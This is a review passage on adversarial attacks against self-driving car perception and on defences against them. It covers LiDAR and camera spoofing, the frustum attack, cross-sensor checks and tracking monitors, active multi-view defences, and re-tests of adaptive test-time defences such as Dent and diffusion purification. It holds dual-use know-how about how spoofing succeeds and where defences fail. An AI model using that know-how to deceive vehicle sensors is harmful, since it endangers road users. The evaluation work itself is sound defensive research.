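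The researchers took cars and pedestrians from recorded street scenes and inserted them into other recordings, without using lasers or other attack hardware. For each object, they added a picture to the image and a cluster of points at the same place in the LiDAR data. An attempt counted as a success if the software reported the right type of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. This happened in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%), for 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians.

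Khan and Hasan conclude that agreement between sensors can defeat fusion. Their experiment does not establish this, because they report no controls with only the LiDAR points, only the picture, or the two in different places. Agreement would explain almost nothing if the points alone had produced 340 detections, and nearly everything if they had produced 20.

The missing control matters more because the software relied on PointPillars, a network that finds objects in LiDAR data. Khan and Hasan describe a version that first attaches image features to each laser point, but they do not measure how much those features affect the result. A survey of 48 studies by Khan, Hasan and colleagues lists PointPillars as a LiDAR algorithm, and Zhu and colleagues used it as their LiDAR detector. Khan and Hasan's version may well have reported the false objects from the laser points alone.

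A LiDAR-only control could have given a very different result in a system that depends on both sensors. For example, most of the fused models that Hallyburton and colleagues tested rarely reported false points placed where the image showed an empty road. Khan and Hasan also do not give the detection rate for genuine cars and pedestrians at the same distances. Their false objects had realistic shapes, so 85.5% could be close to the detector's normal performance. The experiment does show that this software accepts realistic data as real, as one would expect of a detector that does not check where its data came from.

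### Timing on a moving vehicle

Creating such data with real signals would require precise timing on two scales. The coarser scale is the interval between frames. A typical LiDAR completes a scan every 100 milliseconds, and cameras take 10 to 30 pictures a second. Khan and colleagues estimate that the two false signals would have to occur within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers a metre in 50 milliseconds, so the attacker would have to keep updating both signals as the car approached.

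Spoofing also requires precise timing of individual pulses. LiDAR calculates distance from the time light takes to travel out and back, so an error of one nanosecond moves a false point by about 15 centimetres. Most of the newer LiDAR models that Guesmi and Shafique compare vary their pulse timing at random, which makes it harder to place a false point at a chosen distance. Earlier radar spoofing was equally demanding and, according to Zhu and colleagues, needed either synchronisation to less than a nanosecond or a transmitter at a fixed distance and angle. Researchers achieved this by wiring the transmitter to the radar or by keeping both still.

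A false object also has to persist across frames. Khan and Hasan tested 400 separate scenes, not a sequence in which a car approaches one false object. If each frame independently had an 85.5% chance of success, the object would appear in five frames in a row about 46% of the time. Real frames are not independent, and tracking software can bridge gaps, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

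Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and traced how a sensor error would have to pass through a vehicle's software to cause harm. They found that placing a false object within 5 metres of a car remains difficult against modern LiDARs and robust detectors. But if a false vehicle appears further away and seems to move, the car's prediction software may calculate that their paths will cross and make the car brake hard. The false vehicle must last for many frames, which the researchers consider achievable with existing LiDAR spoofing, and the fusion step must accept it.

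A physical object avoids the problem of synchronising signals, but a moving target can still be difficult to attack. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the drones hovered beside a stationary car. If the car had been moving, they would have had to fly alongside it and hold each board at the right angle. Boards fixed to the car would move with it, but the team did not report testing a moving target.

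### How few studies test this

Khan and colleagues' survey covers 48 studies, seven of them on fused systems. Four of those seven attacked more than one sensor, and only Zhu and colleagues attacked three types. Fifteen of the 48 studies included a real-world test, but Khan and colleagues do not report how many of those 15 used a moving vehicle.

Khan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to practical obstacles. An attack on several sensors can require costly synchronised equipment, a closed track, safety drivers and expertise in optics, radio and machine learning. Simulators are cheaper, but they were built to test normal driving and do not model how a laser affects a camera in bright sunlight or how a LiDAR processes a false pulse.

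Another obstacle is that the fusion rules in most commercial vehicles are not public. Researchers have mostly studied Apollo, Autoware and published research models because they can inspect them, and neither Cao's team nor Zhu's tested a closed commercial system. Such a system could be more robust, for example if it has several LiDARs that view an object from different angles, a defence that Cao and colleagues proposed but did not test. The system could also have weaknesses that nobody outside the company has been able to look for.

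Newer work has not closed the gap. In their October 2026 study of camera-radar fusion, Zhou and colleagues left simultaneous attacks on both sensors for future research.

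## Checking sensors against each other and looking again

When an attack deceives one sensor, another often still has accurate data, but a fusion network may never compare the two. A consistency check makes the comparison explicit. Suppose a LiDAR reports a car 20 metres ahead, and a camera faces the same stretch of road. The check has four steps:

1. Predict what the camera should record if the LiDAR is right. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide at 20 metres should be 90 pixels wide in the image (1,000 × 1.8 / 20).
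2. Measure the difference. If the camera software draws a box 92 pixels wide, the difference is 2 pixels.
3. Compare the difference with a threshold. Cars vary in width and the boxes are imprecise, so the designer might allow 15 pixels.
4. Respond if the difference is too large, for example by raising an alarm, ignoring the object or slowing down.

If an attacker shifts the laser points to make the car seem 40 metres away, the predicted width drops to 45 pixels, which fails the check. A shift to 23 metres gives 78 pixels, which passes. The check limits how far an attacker can falsify the distance. A stricter threshold would tighten that limit but reject more genuine cars.

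### Comparing parts of one image

A similar check can work with a single camera. Xiao and colleagues studied networks that give every pixel of a street scene a label such as road, car or pedestrian. Each label depends partly on the surrounding pixels, so an attack prepared for a whole image may fail on a piece cut out of it.

Their check cuts two overlapping squares, each 512 pixels wide, from random places in the image and has the network label them separately. For each class, it divides the number of pixels in the overlap that received that label both times by the number that received it at least once. It averages these ratios over the classes and several pairs of squares, and flags the image as attacked if the average is lower than on normal images.

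In the main test, the researchers altered 500 street photographs so that the network's labels would form a cartoon character or a single block of colour. With five or more pairs of squares, the check separated altered images from normal ones almost perfectly. A simpler check, which compared the labels before and after blurring the image, also separated them almost perfectly.

When the attacker knew about the two checks, the blurring check in some tests rated every altered image as more consistent than the normal ones. The check with random squares remained almost perfect, even though the attacker had optimised each image to mislead the network on a set of random squares as well as on the whole picture. Xiao and colleagues think it held up because there are too many possible squares for an attacker to cover.

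However, these attacks tried to replace the labels of an entire scene. Hiding one pedestrian requires changing far fewer pixels, which might leave most of the overlaps consistent. *ADC* (2021) gives another reason for caution. It tested a different kind of check, based on whether the objects a detector reports fit their context. Attacks designed to defeat both the detector and the check typically misled the detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the check more than 80% of the time.

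### Testing laser points against physics

Other checks use what engineers know about how light and solid objects behave. In their study of the frustum attack, which places false laser points in line with a real car, Hallyburton and colleagues considered four defences against LiDAR spoofing:

- CARLO rejects an object if many laser points lie behind it. This is the defence, described earlier, that attackers could turn against real cars.
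- ShadowCatcher looks for the empty region, or shadow, that a solid object leaves behind it in the laser data.
- SVF changes the detection network itself, adding a confidence score to each laser point based on how the scene looks from the front.
- LIFE compares the objects found by camera and LiDAR, and also checks the raw data from the two sensors against each other.

CARLO and SVF worked well against false cars placed on open road just ahead, but CARLO gave almost no protection at 30 metres. Fewer pulses reach the area a distant object covers, so a false object there looks more like a real one. An attacker could start a false car at 40 metres and move it closer, so the driving software would already be tracking it when it came within CARLO's useful range.

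ShadowCatcher performed worse than its designers had reported. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, the original study had used its test data to adjust the settings and had relied on the true positions of objects, which a car on the road does not have.

None of the four defences stops the frustum attack, although the researchers tested only the first three and relied on reasoning for LIFE. False points behind a real car lie in that car's shadow, so few genuine points appear beyond them. The camera also shows a car in the same direction as the false points. Physics-based checks also fail against the altered traffic cone, because it is a solid object that blocks light normally.

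### Following an object over time

Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, tested two defences that follow objects from frame to frame. They assumed an attacker who has tampered with the LiDAR's hardware or software and can change the distances it reports, but not the directions. The attacker has no access to the car's other sensors or driving software.

Tracking software normally keeps a score of how likely each object is to be real. The score rises when a sensor detects the object near its predicted position and falls when a sensor misses it. The drop is larger if the sensor reliably detects real objects. If a camera detects 90% of real cars, a miss changes the score by log(1 − 0.9), or about −2.3.

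Under this rule, one corrupted sensor can outweigh an uncorrupted one. If each LiDAR detection adds 3 points and each camera miss subtracts 2.3, a false car that only the LiDAR detects gains 0.7 points per frame. The first defence, a disagreement monitor, also keeps a separate score for each sensor. After five frames the LiDAR's score is +15 and the camera's is −11.5. This gap is too wide, so the monitor rejects the object.

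The monitor can still miss a frustum attack, because the camera detects a real car in the same direction. The second defence therefore also estimates distance from contextual clues in the camera image. Each sensor's software tracks objects in three dimensions independently, and the system then combines the resulting tracks. If the LiDAR places a car much closer than the camera does, the tracks do not match.

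The researchers altered the LiDAR data in 36 recorded scenes from the KITTI dataset and 135 from the nuScenes dataset. The table gives the share of scenes in which an attack made the car perceive more danger than it did without the attack, with KITTI first. In the replay attack, the LiDAR repeats its recent data in reverse order. The last column, for KITTI only, shows how many more real objects the system missed per frame when the attacker erased one from the LiDAR data.

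| Design | False object | Reverse replay | Frustum attack | Extra objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 97% / 100% | 36% / 32% | 65% / 67% | 0.49 |
| Ordinary fusion | 56% / 36% | 44% / 23% | 60% / 57% | 0.06 |
| Fusion with monitor | 25% / 22% | 17% / 14% | 35% / 41% | 0.42 |
| Separate tracks | 3% / 2% | 14% / 2% | 0% / 1% | 0.43 |

Hallyburton and colleagues report in their introduction that the monitor cut the success of false-object attacks to under 20%, and that separate tracks cut safety-critical incidents to under 5% for every attack. In the detailed results, however, the monitor still left 22% to 25% of scenes unsafe. The under-5% figure for separate tracks holds if the two datasets are pooled, but reverse replay succeeded in 14% of KITTI scenes.

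More seriously, the last column shows that both defences often discarded real objects that the attacker had erased from the LiDAR data. Ordinary fusion usually kept these objects because the camera still detected them, but the defences treat a disagreement between sensors as a sign of a false object. The safety figures do not reflect this failure because they count only false alarms, not cases in which the car wrongly treats the road as clear.

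The researchers used the same attack settings in every run, with little tuning, so the attacks were not adaptive. They note that an attacker who adjusted the settings could do better. The design with separate tracks also missed somewhat more objects than the other designs when there was no attack.

### How often a check is wrong

A car might run a check ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If the check wrongly reports a conflict 0.1% of the time, it produces 36 false alarms an hour. Even if the car met a real attack once in every 10,000 hours of driving, which is probably a large overestimate, it would have 360,000 false alarms for each real attack.

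Acting only after three alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but much less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent. With independent errors, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. But the usual causes of error, such as glare, a dirty lens or a misaligned sensor, last for many frames. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the 36 false alarms an hour come in about 3.6 bursts, and 81% of the bursts last at least three frames. The system would then still act on about 2.9 false alarms an hour.

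Waiting for ten alarms in a row would reduce this to about 1.4 an hour. It would also take a second, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres.

Short recordings can't show that a check's false alarm rate is low enough. Each dataset in the 2023 study contained 5,400 frames, or nine minutes of driving at ten frames a second. To show with 95% confidence that a check causes fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours of driving with no false alarms.

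### What to do when sensors disagree

When two sensors disagree, it may be unclear which one is wrong. The system therefore needs a rule for what to do next, and an attacker who knows that rule can exploit it.

If a car brakes hard whenever its sensors disagree, anyone who can make them disagree can stop it, perhaps in front of a lorry. Hallyburton and colleagues got a similar result in a simulator, where Baidu's Apollo driving software braked hard for a false object even though its camera data was accurate. If the car instead ignores objects that only one sensor detects, an attacker can hide a real car by removing it from one sensor's data. If it switches off the sensor that looks suspect, an attacker can make the accurate one look suspect.

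An attacker gains less from a milder response, in which the car treats a disputed object as possibly real, slows down gently and keeps measuring. Braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but only 16 metres from 15 metres per second. A small reduction in speed therefore adds a large margin of safety if the object turns out to be real. This response limits disruption but doesn't prevent it, because repeated false alarms would still delay the car and annoy its passengers.

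Developers disagree about whether using several types of sensor is worth the conflicts between them. In August 2025 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, wrote on X that LiDAR and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention". He asked which sensor should take priority if they disagree with the cameras, and said that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, takes the opposite view. Its sixth-generation system, presented in August 2024, has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, and Waymo said their overlapping fields of view would cover the car's surroundings by day and night and in a range of weather.

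Musk's question matters because a poor answer can do harm, as the experiments above show. CARLO let attackers hide real cars, and the disagreement monitor discarded objects that ordinary fusion would have kept. But removing the LiDAR leaves the camera's errors in place and takes away one way of noticing them. A car with several cameras also has to decide what to do when their images conflict.

The attack studies modestly favour keeping the extra sensors. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, detectors that used LiDAR as well as cameras resisted a printed patch only slightly better than a camera-only detector. These results are weak evidence about ordinary driving, where the dispute is over how often each design crashes. A fair comparison would need crash rates for cars that differ mainly in their sensors, but Tesla's and Waymo's cars also differ in software, maps and operating areas.

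### Sensors that test their own echoes

Some sensors can test whether a signal is genuine without help from another sensor. A LiDAR or radar sends a signal and measures the echo, so it can vary the signal unpredictably and check that the echo varies in the same way. For example, it might skip one pulse in ten at random. If an echo arrives when the sensor sent nothing, something else must have produced it. An attacker who transmits continuously has a 90% chance of going unnoticed at each pulse, but only a 0.5% chance over 50 pulses.

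A faster attacker can wait for each pulse before sending a false echo. This is roughly how the LiDAR spoofers that Hallyburton and colleagues describe work. A light detector picks up the sensor's pulse, and a laser sends a false echo after a chosen delay. If the sensor skips a pulse, the spoofer sends nothing. However, a spoofer that waits can only make an object appear further away than the spoofer itself, because its false echo cannot arrive before a real echo from its own position would. To make an object appear closer, the attacker has to predict the next pulse, and random timing prevents that.

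This kind of test misses some attacks. An altered traffic cone returns genuine echoes, and a LiDAR with tampered hardware can change the measured distances after the echo has passed the test. Cameras and satellite receivers send out no signal, so they have no echo to check, but a camera can move and take another picture.

### Moving to get another view

*Embodied Active Defense* (EAD) trains a system to choose where to point its camera next. The system alternates between two networks. The first takes the current image and a memory of earlier ones, then gives an answer and updates the memory. The second uses the memory to select how to turn the camera. In the face-recognition tests, the system gave its final answer after four views.

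In theory, the best next view is the one that most reduces the system's uncertainty, or entropy, written H:

gain = H(y | b) − H(y | b, o)

Here y is the correct answer, b is the memory so far and o is the next view. If two people are equally likely to be the one in the picture, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If another view makes one of them 90% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The system learns from simulated examples which movements tend to help, rather than calculating the gain for every possible view. The training images contained patches of random noise, not patches from any particular attack.

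The tests of EAD used simulated 3D faces wearing glasses with a printed patch that covered 8% of the image. The attacker tried either to pass as someone else (impersonation) or to avoid being recognised (dodging). The most relevant attack, Face3DAdv, creates patches that keep working when the viewing angle changes by up to 15 degrees. It succeeded at least 89% of the time without a defence, but with EAD it succeeded in 7.2% of impersonation attempts and 13.7% of dodging attempts. Accuracy on normal faces rose from 88.9% to 90.5%.

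Part of the experiment shows why this worked. The researchers built the defence up in stages and measured how often Face3DAdv achieved an impersonation:

| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser, several random views | 76.8% |
| Network with memory, random views | 30.8% |
| Network with memory, chosen views | 11.3% |
| The same, also trained with noise patches | 7.2% |

Several random views defeated three other attacks, which succeeded only 4% to 8% of the time, but did not defeat a patch designed to work from many angles. Views from one camera share a weakness, much as identical sensors do. Most of the improvement came from a network trained to combine the views, and choosing the views well reduced the attack's success further.

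In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew both networks. The simplest approach, optimising the patch over random camera movements within EAD's range, succeeded in 8.3% of impersonation attempts and 22.1% of dodging attempts. Calculating the patch through all four steps of the real system did slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the long calculation gave poor guidance on how to improve the patch. A better attack might therefore succeed more often. Patch size also matters, as even the ordinary Face3DAdv attack succeeded in 34.8% of dodging attempts when the patch covered 12% of the image.

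EAD was less effective for object detection in a driving simulator, where the patches were on roadside billboards. The attacks lowered the detector's score from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2. EAD raised it to about 39.4, recovering roughly half of the loss.

#### Planning several views ahead

EAD often returns to angles it has already tried because it chooses each view for its immediate benefit. Training EAD also requires a simulator with equations for exactly how each movement changes the image, which many simulators lack. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Rein-EAD) learns by trial and error instead. After each movement, it receives a reward based on how much its error has fallen since the previous view. It learns to maximise the total reward over up to 16 views, so it can accept a less useful view now if that leads to a better one later.

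On faces, Rein-EAD resisted adaptive attacks better than EAD did, but was no better against the ordinary Face3DAdv attack. The most successful adaptive attack had a success rate of 7.4% for impersonation and 14.4% for dodging, compared with 9.4% and 22.1% against EAD. Accuracy on normal faces was slightly lower, at 89.0%.

The second test used scanned everyday objects with a patch covering a fifth of each object. Ordinary attacks succeeded against Rein-EAD less than 5% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time. The best of the other defences in the comparison failed 45% of the time. In the third test, on simulated vehicles with a patch on the side, the undefended detector's score fell from 81.0 to between 28.5 and 38.9, while Rein-EAD scored at least 82.0 under the same attacks. These attacks targeted the underlying detector, so the vehicle result is weaker evidence than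 the adaptive tests on faces and objects.

#### The time and space to look again

EAD needs about 11.5 milliseconds of computing time per face, similar to several defences that use a single image. That figure excludes the time needed to move the camera. If each movement took a tenth of a second, EAD's three movements would take 0.3 seconds and Rein-EAD's fifteen would take 1.5 seconds. A person waiting at a locked door would hardly notice either delay, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 6 metres during EAD's movements and 30 metres during Rein-EAD's.

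The camera's range of movement also matters. In the face tests, the camera could turn about 20 degrees to either side. In the object tests, it could view the object from either side, from directly overhead, or from anywhere in between. A drone or a robot arm could do much of this, but a car cannot circle the vehicle in front of it. It can only use the views it gets as it drives on, or images from its other cameras. These experiments were all simulated, so they also leave out motion blur and camera positioning errors.

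Moving the camera combines the two proposals from 2021, because the defence adapts by taking a new measurement. A view from the side can reveal what the patch covers in the original image. A defence that only reprocesses that image may interpret it better, but it cannot recover the covered part.

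## Defences that adjust to each input

A website that screens uploaded photographs has only the image it received, so a defence can adapt to that image only by changing how it is processed. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do this. Input cleaning, or purification, alters the image before passing it to an unchanged classifier. Model adaptation leaves the image unchanged and adjusts some of the classifier's parameters or intermediate values for that image. Engineers can often add either method to a trained model without retraining it.

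### How Dent works

Dent, the defence that Hendrycks and colleagues cited as their example of adaptation, mainly changes the model. It works in four steps:

1. A batch of images arrives, typically 128, and the classifier calculates a probability for every class on each image.
2. Dent calculates the entropy of these answers, −Σ p log p, which is higher the less sure the classifier is.
3. Dent changes a small set of parameters, which rescale and shift the network's intermediate values, in the direction that lowers the entropy. It can also blur the image, and it chooses the amount of blur by the same rule.
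4. After up to 30 rounds of this, Dent gives its answers and restores the original parameters for the next batch.

Attacks push an image across the boundary between two classes, and Wang and colleagues reasoned that lowering the entropy would counter this by pushing answers away from the boundary. But Dent doesn't use the correct label, so it can make the classifier more certain of a wrong answer.

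In the first results, Dent raised the robust accuracies of three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from 59.5%, 43.2% and 41.4% to 74.7%, 52.3% and 47.6%. A version that adjusts separate parameters for each image reached 82.3%, 71.8% and 64.4% in six rounds. Accuracy on normal images stayed about the same. The main drawback was the extra computation. On an ordinary model, ten rounds took about 26 times as much computation as a single answer without Dent.

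Wang and colleagues also tried two attacks aimed at Dent. One prepared the altered images against the unchanged model, and the other mixed one altered image with 15 normal ones. Dent still did better than the static model, which they took as a sign that adjusting after the attack gave it an advantage.

### Why the last move may not help

Write g(x) for the cleaned image and t(x) for the adjusted parameters. The whole system then computes

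F(x) = f(g(x); t(x))

If g and t follow fixed rules and depend only on x, then F always gives the same output for the same input. The adjustment the defender makes after receiving the input is therefore part of the target, and an attacker who knows the rules can search for a change d that makes F(x + d) wrong.

F may still be more robust than f, as a larger or better-trained network may be, but the adjustment itself cannot be the source of the gain. The gain could come from extra computation, which can make F a more capable function than f. It could also come from hidden randomness, so that the attacker knows only the range of functions the system might use, or from extra data, such as the other images in a batch.

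F can also be hard to attack without being robust. Most strong attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Because F runs dozens of adjustment rounds, the gradient may take a lot of computation, be badly scaled or be undefined. A tester who uses a weaker attack instead will then record a misleadingly high robust accuracy.

The anti-adversary, one of the defences that Croce and colleagues examined, shows how much an evaluation can overstate robustness. It alters each image to raise the classifier's confidence in whatever label the classifier chose first. That almost never changes the label, so the defended and static classifiers give practically the same answers and must be equally robust. Its designers nevertheless reported a robust accuracy of 79.2%. The defence had made the classifier so confident everywhere that attacks could no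 longer use its confidence scores to work out how to change an image. An attack that uses only the final label cut robust accuracy to 66.6%, the same as for the static model.

### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 with attacks adapted to each one. In the table, "static model" means the same classifier without the defence, and the last column compares the time per answer.

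| Defence | Claimed | Re-tested | Static model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Counter-attacks all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Makes altered copies of the image match | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds a stabilising layer to the model | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Alters the image until an attack detector accepts it | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
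| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Repairs the image with a network from training | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Corrects the model's intermediate values | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Cleans the image using a second training task | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

The attack limit was 8/255 except for the defence that corrects intermediate values, where it was 2/255. That defence's designers had reported about 50%, but Croce and colleagues obtained 34.5% when they repeated the original test.

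The first five defences started from a model that was already robust through adversarial training. None of them improved it, and four made it weaker. Some of these losses were only one or two points, and most of the tests used 1,000 images, so chance may explain part of them. The copy-matching defence may also have done worse because the researchers had to cut its batches from 512 images to 50. Overall, these defences seem to have added a lot of computing time for no benefit.

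The other four started from models with little or no robustness and made them somewhat more robust. The generative model raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, so extra computation and randomness can help. But adversarial training achieves much more without increasing the time per answer. The best static model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28%.

### What went wrong in the first tests

Several teams had tested their defences on images made by attacking the static model. Many used AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks that returns the original photograph when it fails to mislead the model. A robust static model resists the attack on more than half of the images, so the defences received mostly unaltered photographs and classified them easily. The stabilising layer scored 60.9% in a test like this. When Croce and colleagues instead passed on the most damaging version of every image,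 including those that had not misled the static model, it scored 52.2%.

The attacks that succeeded were also weak tests of a defence that adjusts to each input. AutoAttack isn't designed to make a model confident in its error, so many of its images lie just across the decision boundary. A small adjustment in any direction may move them back.

Other tests used a poor gradient. A common shortcut calculates the gradient as though cleaning left the image unchanged, which is reasonable for a light blur but not for a long series of changes. The original test of the generative defence used this shortcut even though the exact gradient was available. With the exact gradient, averaged over 200 random runs, ten attack steps were enough to reach 33.7%. Against the defence with a second training task, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients from all the partly cleaned images, which steered every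 stage of the cleaning towards an error.

The original tests of that last defence contained warning signs. A one-step attack often did more damage than a many-step attack, which should not happen because the longer attack can do everything the shorter one can. In two other cases, an attack designed for the defence did worse than a general one, which suggests the tailored attack was faulty.

### Dent and confident mistakes

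In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested Dent, which was not among the nine, along with other defences that learn from the inputs they are about to classify. These defences are hard to attack because the altered images change the model, so an image that misleads one adjusted model may fail against the new model it produces. The researchers' attack therefore runs the defence repeatedly, saves each adjusted model and looks for alterations that mislead all the saved models.

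A simpler attack worked about as well against Dent. It targeted only the static model but looked for errors that the model would make with high confidence. If the classifier is already confident in a wrong label, the entropy is low and Dent is likely to change little. The attacker doesn't need to predict Dent's adjustment, because it tends to reinforce the wrong label. Wang and colleagues had also prepared attacks against the static model, but with AutoAttack.

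Chen and colleagues tested Dent on seven adversarially trained models. When they applied AutoAttack to the full defence, robust accuracy was between 62.8% and 80.1%. Their own attacks reduced it to between 39.1% and 59.3%. Dent ranged from 0.6 points worse to 2.4 points better than the static models.

Dent did worse still when the attacker could choose the order of the images. The researchers collected up to 256 altered images and sorted them by label before submitting them. Dent's robust accuracy was then 2.5 to 7.7 points lower than that of the static models. The version they tested encourages varied predictions within each batch, which probably reduces accuracy when most of the images belong to the same few classes.

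For each input, another defence in the study retrains the model on the most similar training images. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, it appeared to reach 94.2% robust accuracy, but the new attacks reduced this to 8.0%. With an adversarially trained model, it reached 39.6%, lower than the static model's 44.3%.

### Seeing a batch before answering

Extra data is a firmer basis for improvement than extra rounds of adjustment. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee for a system that receives a batch of unlabelled inputs before answering and may refuse to answer some of them. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and can replace any inputs in the batch with others, however different.

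A filter that inspects a whole batch can refuse fewer items, without risking many errors, than one that judges each item separately. Suppose a filter has to block items whose score falls within some interval on a line, but all its training examples are harmless. The banned interval could lie in any gap between two of those examples. A filter that judged each item separately would have to refuse every item in every gap, or risk letting an attacker fill one gap with banned items. A filter that can inspect the batch needs to refuse only the items in gaps where many new items have appeared. Few items remain, so it can make only a few errors on them.

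The general algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then searches for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. Rejectron rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

The proof assumes that the correct rule is among the classifiers the algorithm searches. That rule agrees with h on the training examples, since h made no errors there. If h were wrong on many of the inputs that the system had not refused, the correct rule would be a rival and the search would have continued. When the search stops, h is therefore wrong on few of those inputs. The algorithm also rarely refuses normal inputs, because it never refuses a training example and normal inputs come from the same source.

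With high probability, the error rate and the share of normal inputs refused are each at most about

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and also the number of inputs in the batch. The VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are, is the largest number of examples that they can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the limit is about 6%. For a modern neural network, d is likely to be in the millions, so the formula gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

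The guarantee limits refusals only for inputs that the attacker did not alter. If an attacker alters a whole batch, the system may refuse all of it, which keeps errors low but stops the service. The approach can still handle Goodfellow's example of an attacker who finds one misclassified image and submits it thousands of times, because the copies stand out in a batch even if a single one looks normal. A follow-up paper, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), credits Goldwasser and colleagues with proving that a system needs the unlabelled inputs to obtain such guarantees.

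Chen and colleagues tested a practical version with neural networks on German traffic signs. It trains one network to distinguish the batch from the training images and refuses any image that looks clearly new. This worked against a common attack but failed in two other tests. A different attack produced altered signs so similar to normal ones that they passed the check and caused many errors. The system also refused every sign in a slightly brightened set, even though the classifier alone got 98.9% of them right. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which doesn't cover networks this flexible and doesn't guarantee that images that differ from the training data will be accepted.

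### What hidden randomness can add

Croce and colleagues measured the effect of randomness in the defence that makes altered copies match. Robust accuracy was 58.4% when the attacker could not see the defence's random choices and 56.4% when the researchers fixed those choices in advance, so hiding them added about two percentage points.

Chen and colleagues found a larger benefit by adversarially training a new model each time a batch of images arrived. The training used random choices made after the attacker had committed to the altered images. The attacker could train similar models but could not inspect the new one. Against the strongest attack they tried, which targeted ten such similar models at once, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.12%, compared with 45.29% for one fixed model.

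This does help against those attacks, but it requires a full training run for every batch. The randomness protects the model in much the same way as keeping an ordinary model secret. In both cases, an attacker who can submit many inputs to the same model and see its answers may gradually learn what was meant to be hidden.

Randomness can also help an attacker who can try again. If a system classifies an altered image correctly 90% of the time, someone who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The system can reduce this risk by voting over several random runs, which multiplies the computation required.

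Some designers avoid relying on secrecy. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tested a cleaning method against an attacker who knew the random number generator and its starting value, which made the defence a fixed function. It reported higher robust accuracy than other cleaning methods, though its attack on the full system used an approximate gradient.

### Cleaning with diffusion models

Since 2022, much of the work on input cleaning has used diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. The defence adds enough random noise to the image to mask the attacker's small change, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. More noise masks the attack better but also destroys more of the detail that the classifier needs.

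*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that cleaning rarely recovers the original photograph. It usually weakens or redirects the attacker's change, and diffusion models substantially alter even normal images. An attack that calculates gradients as if cleaning left the image unchanged therefore uses poor ones, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence is strong.

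Calculating the exact gradient is computationally demanding. According to *NADD* (2026), removing the noise can take several hundred steps, and an attacker has to trace each pixel's effect through all of them. The early defence DiffPure came with a less demanding method that only approximated the gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that later studies found diffusion defences much less robust under stronger attacks. Its own method calculates the exact gradient using an amount of memory that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

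Testing standards have risen accordingly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, and instead uses a 200-step attack that averages 20 random runs at each step. This requires 4,000 complete cleanings per image, which explains why earlier researchers were tempted to use tests that need less computation.

A small experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the choice of attack matters. The first attack, which used a separate network to imitate the cleaning, failed completely, and the defence did better on the altered images than on normal ones. The second attack used 100 steps against a weaker defence with only nine diffusion steps. It started with 64 correctly classified images and ended with an estimated worst-case robustness of 14.1%, or nine images. This attack took two days on two powerful graphics processors. Some of the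 errors may not be due to the attack, because the random cleaning sometimes causes misclassifications by itself.

Making attacks computationally demanding gives some protection against people with few resources. But it is a weak basis for security, because the defender has to use computation to clean every incoming image, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

### An attack that gave away the answer

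Newer defences protect models such as CLIP, which matches images with text. CLIP turns the image and each possible label into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the label whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. It can classify images in categories it was never specifically trained on, but small attacks reduce its accuracy almost to zero.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects the image's embedding instead of cleaning the image or retraining the model. It makes five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated, and compares their embeddings with the original's. The differences point in various directions for a normal image but tend to line up for an attacked one, because flipping or rotating it partly undoes the attack. If the directions are similar enough, ATAC treats the image as attacked and shifts its embedding along the average difference.

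In the main test, on 13 collections of images, ATAC had an average robust accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier defence tested. Its accuracy on normal images was only 60.2%, which was lower than its accuracy on attacked images and slightly below the 62.6% of CLIP alone.

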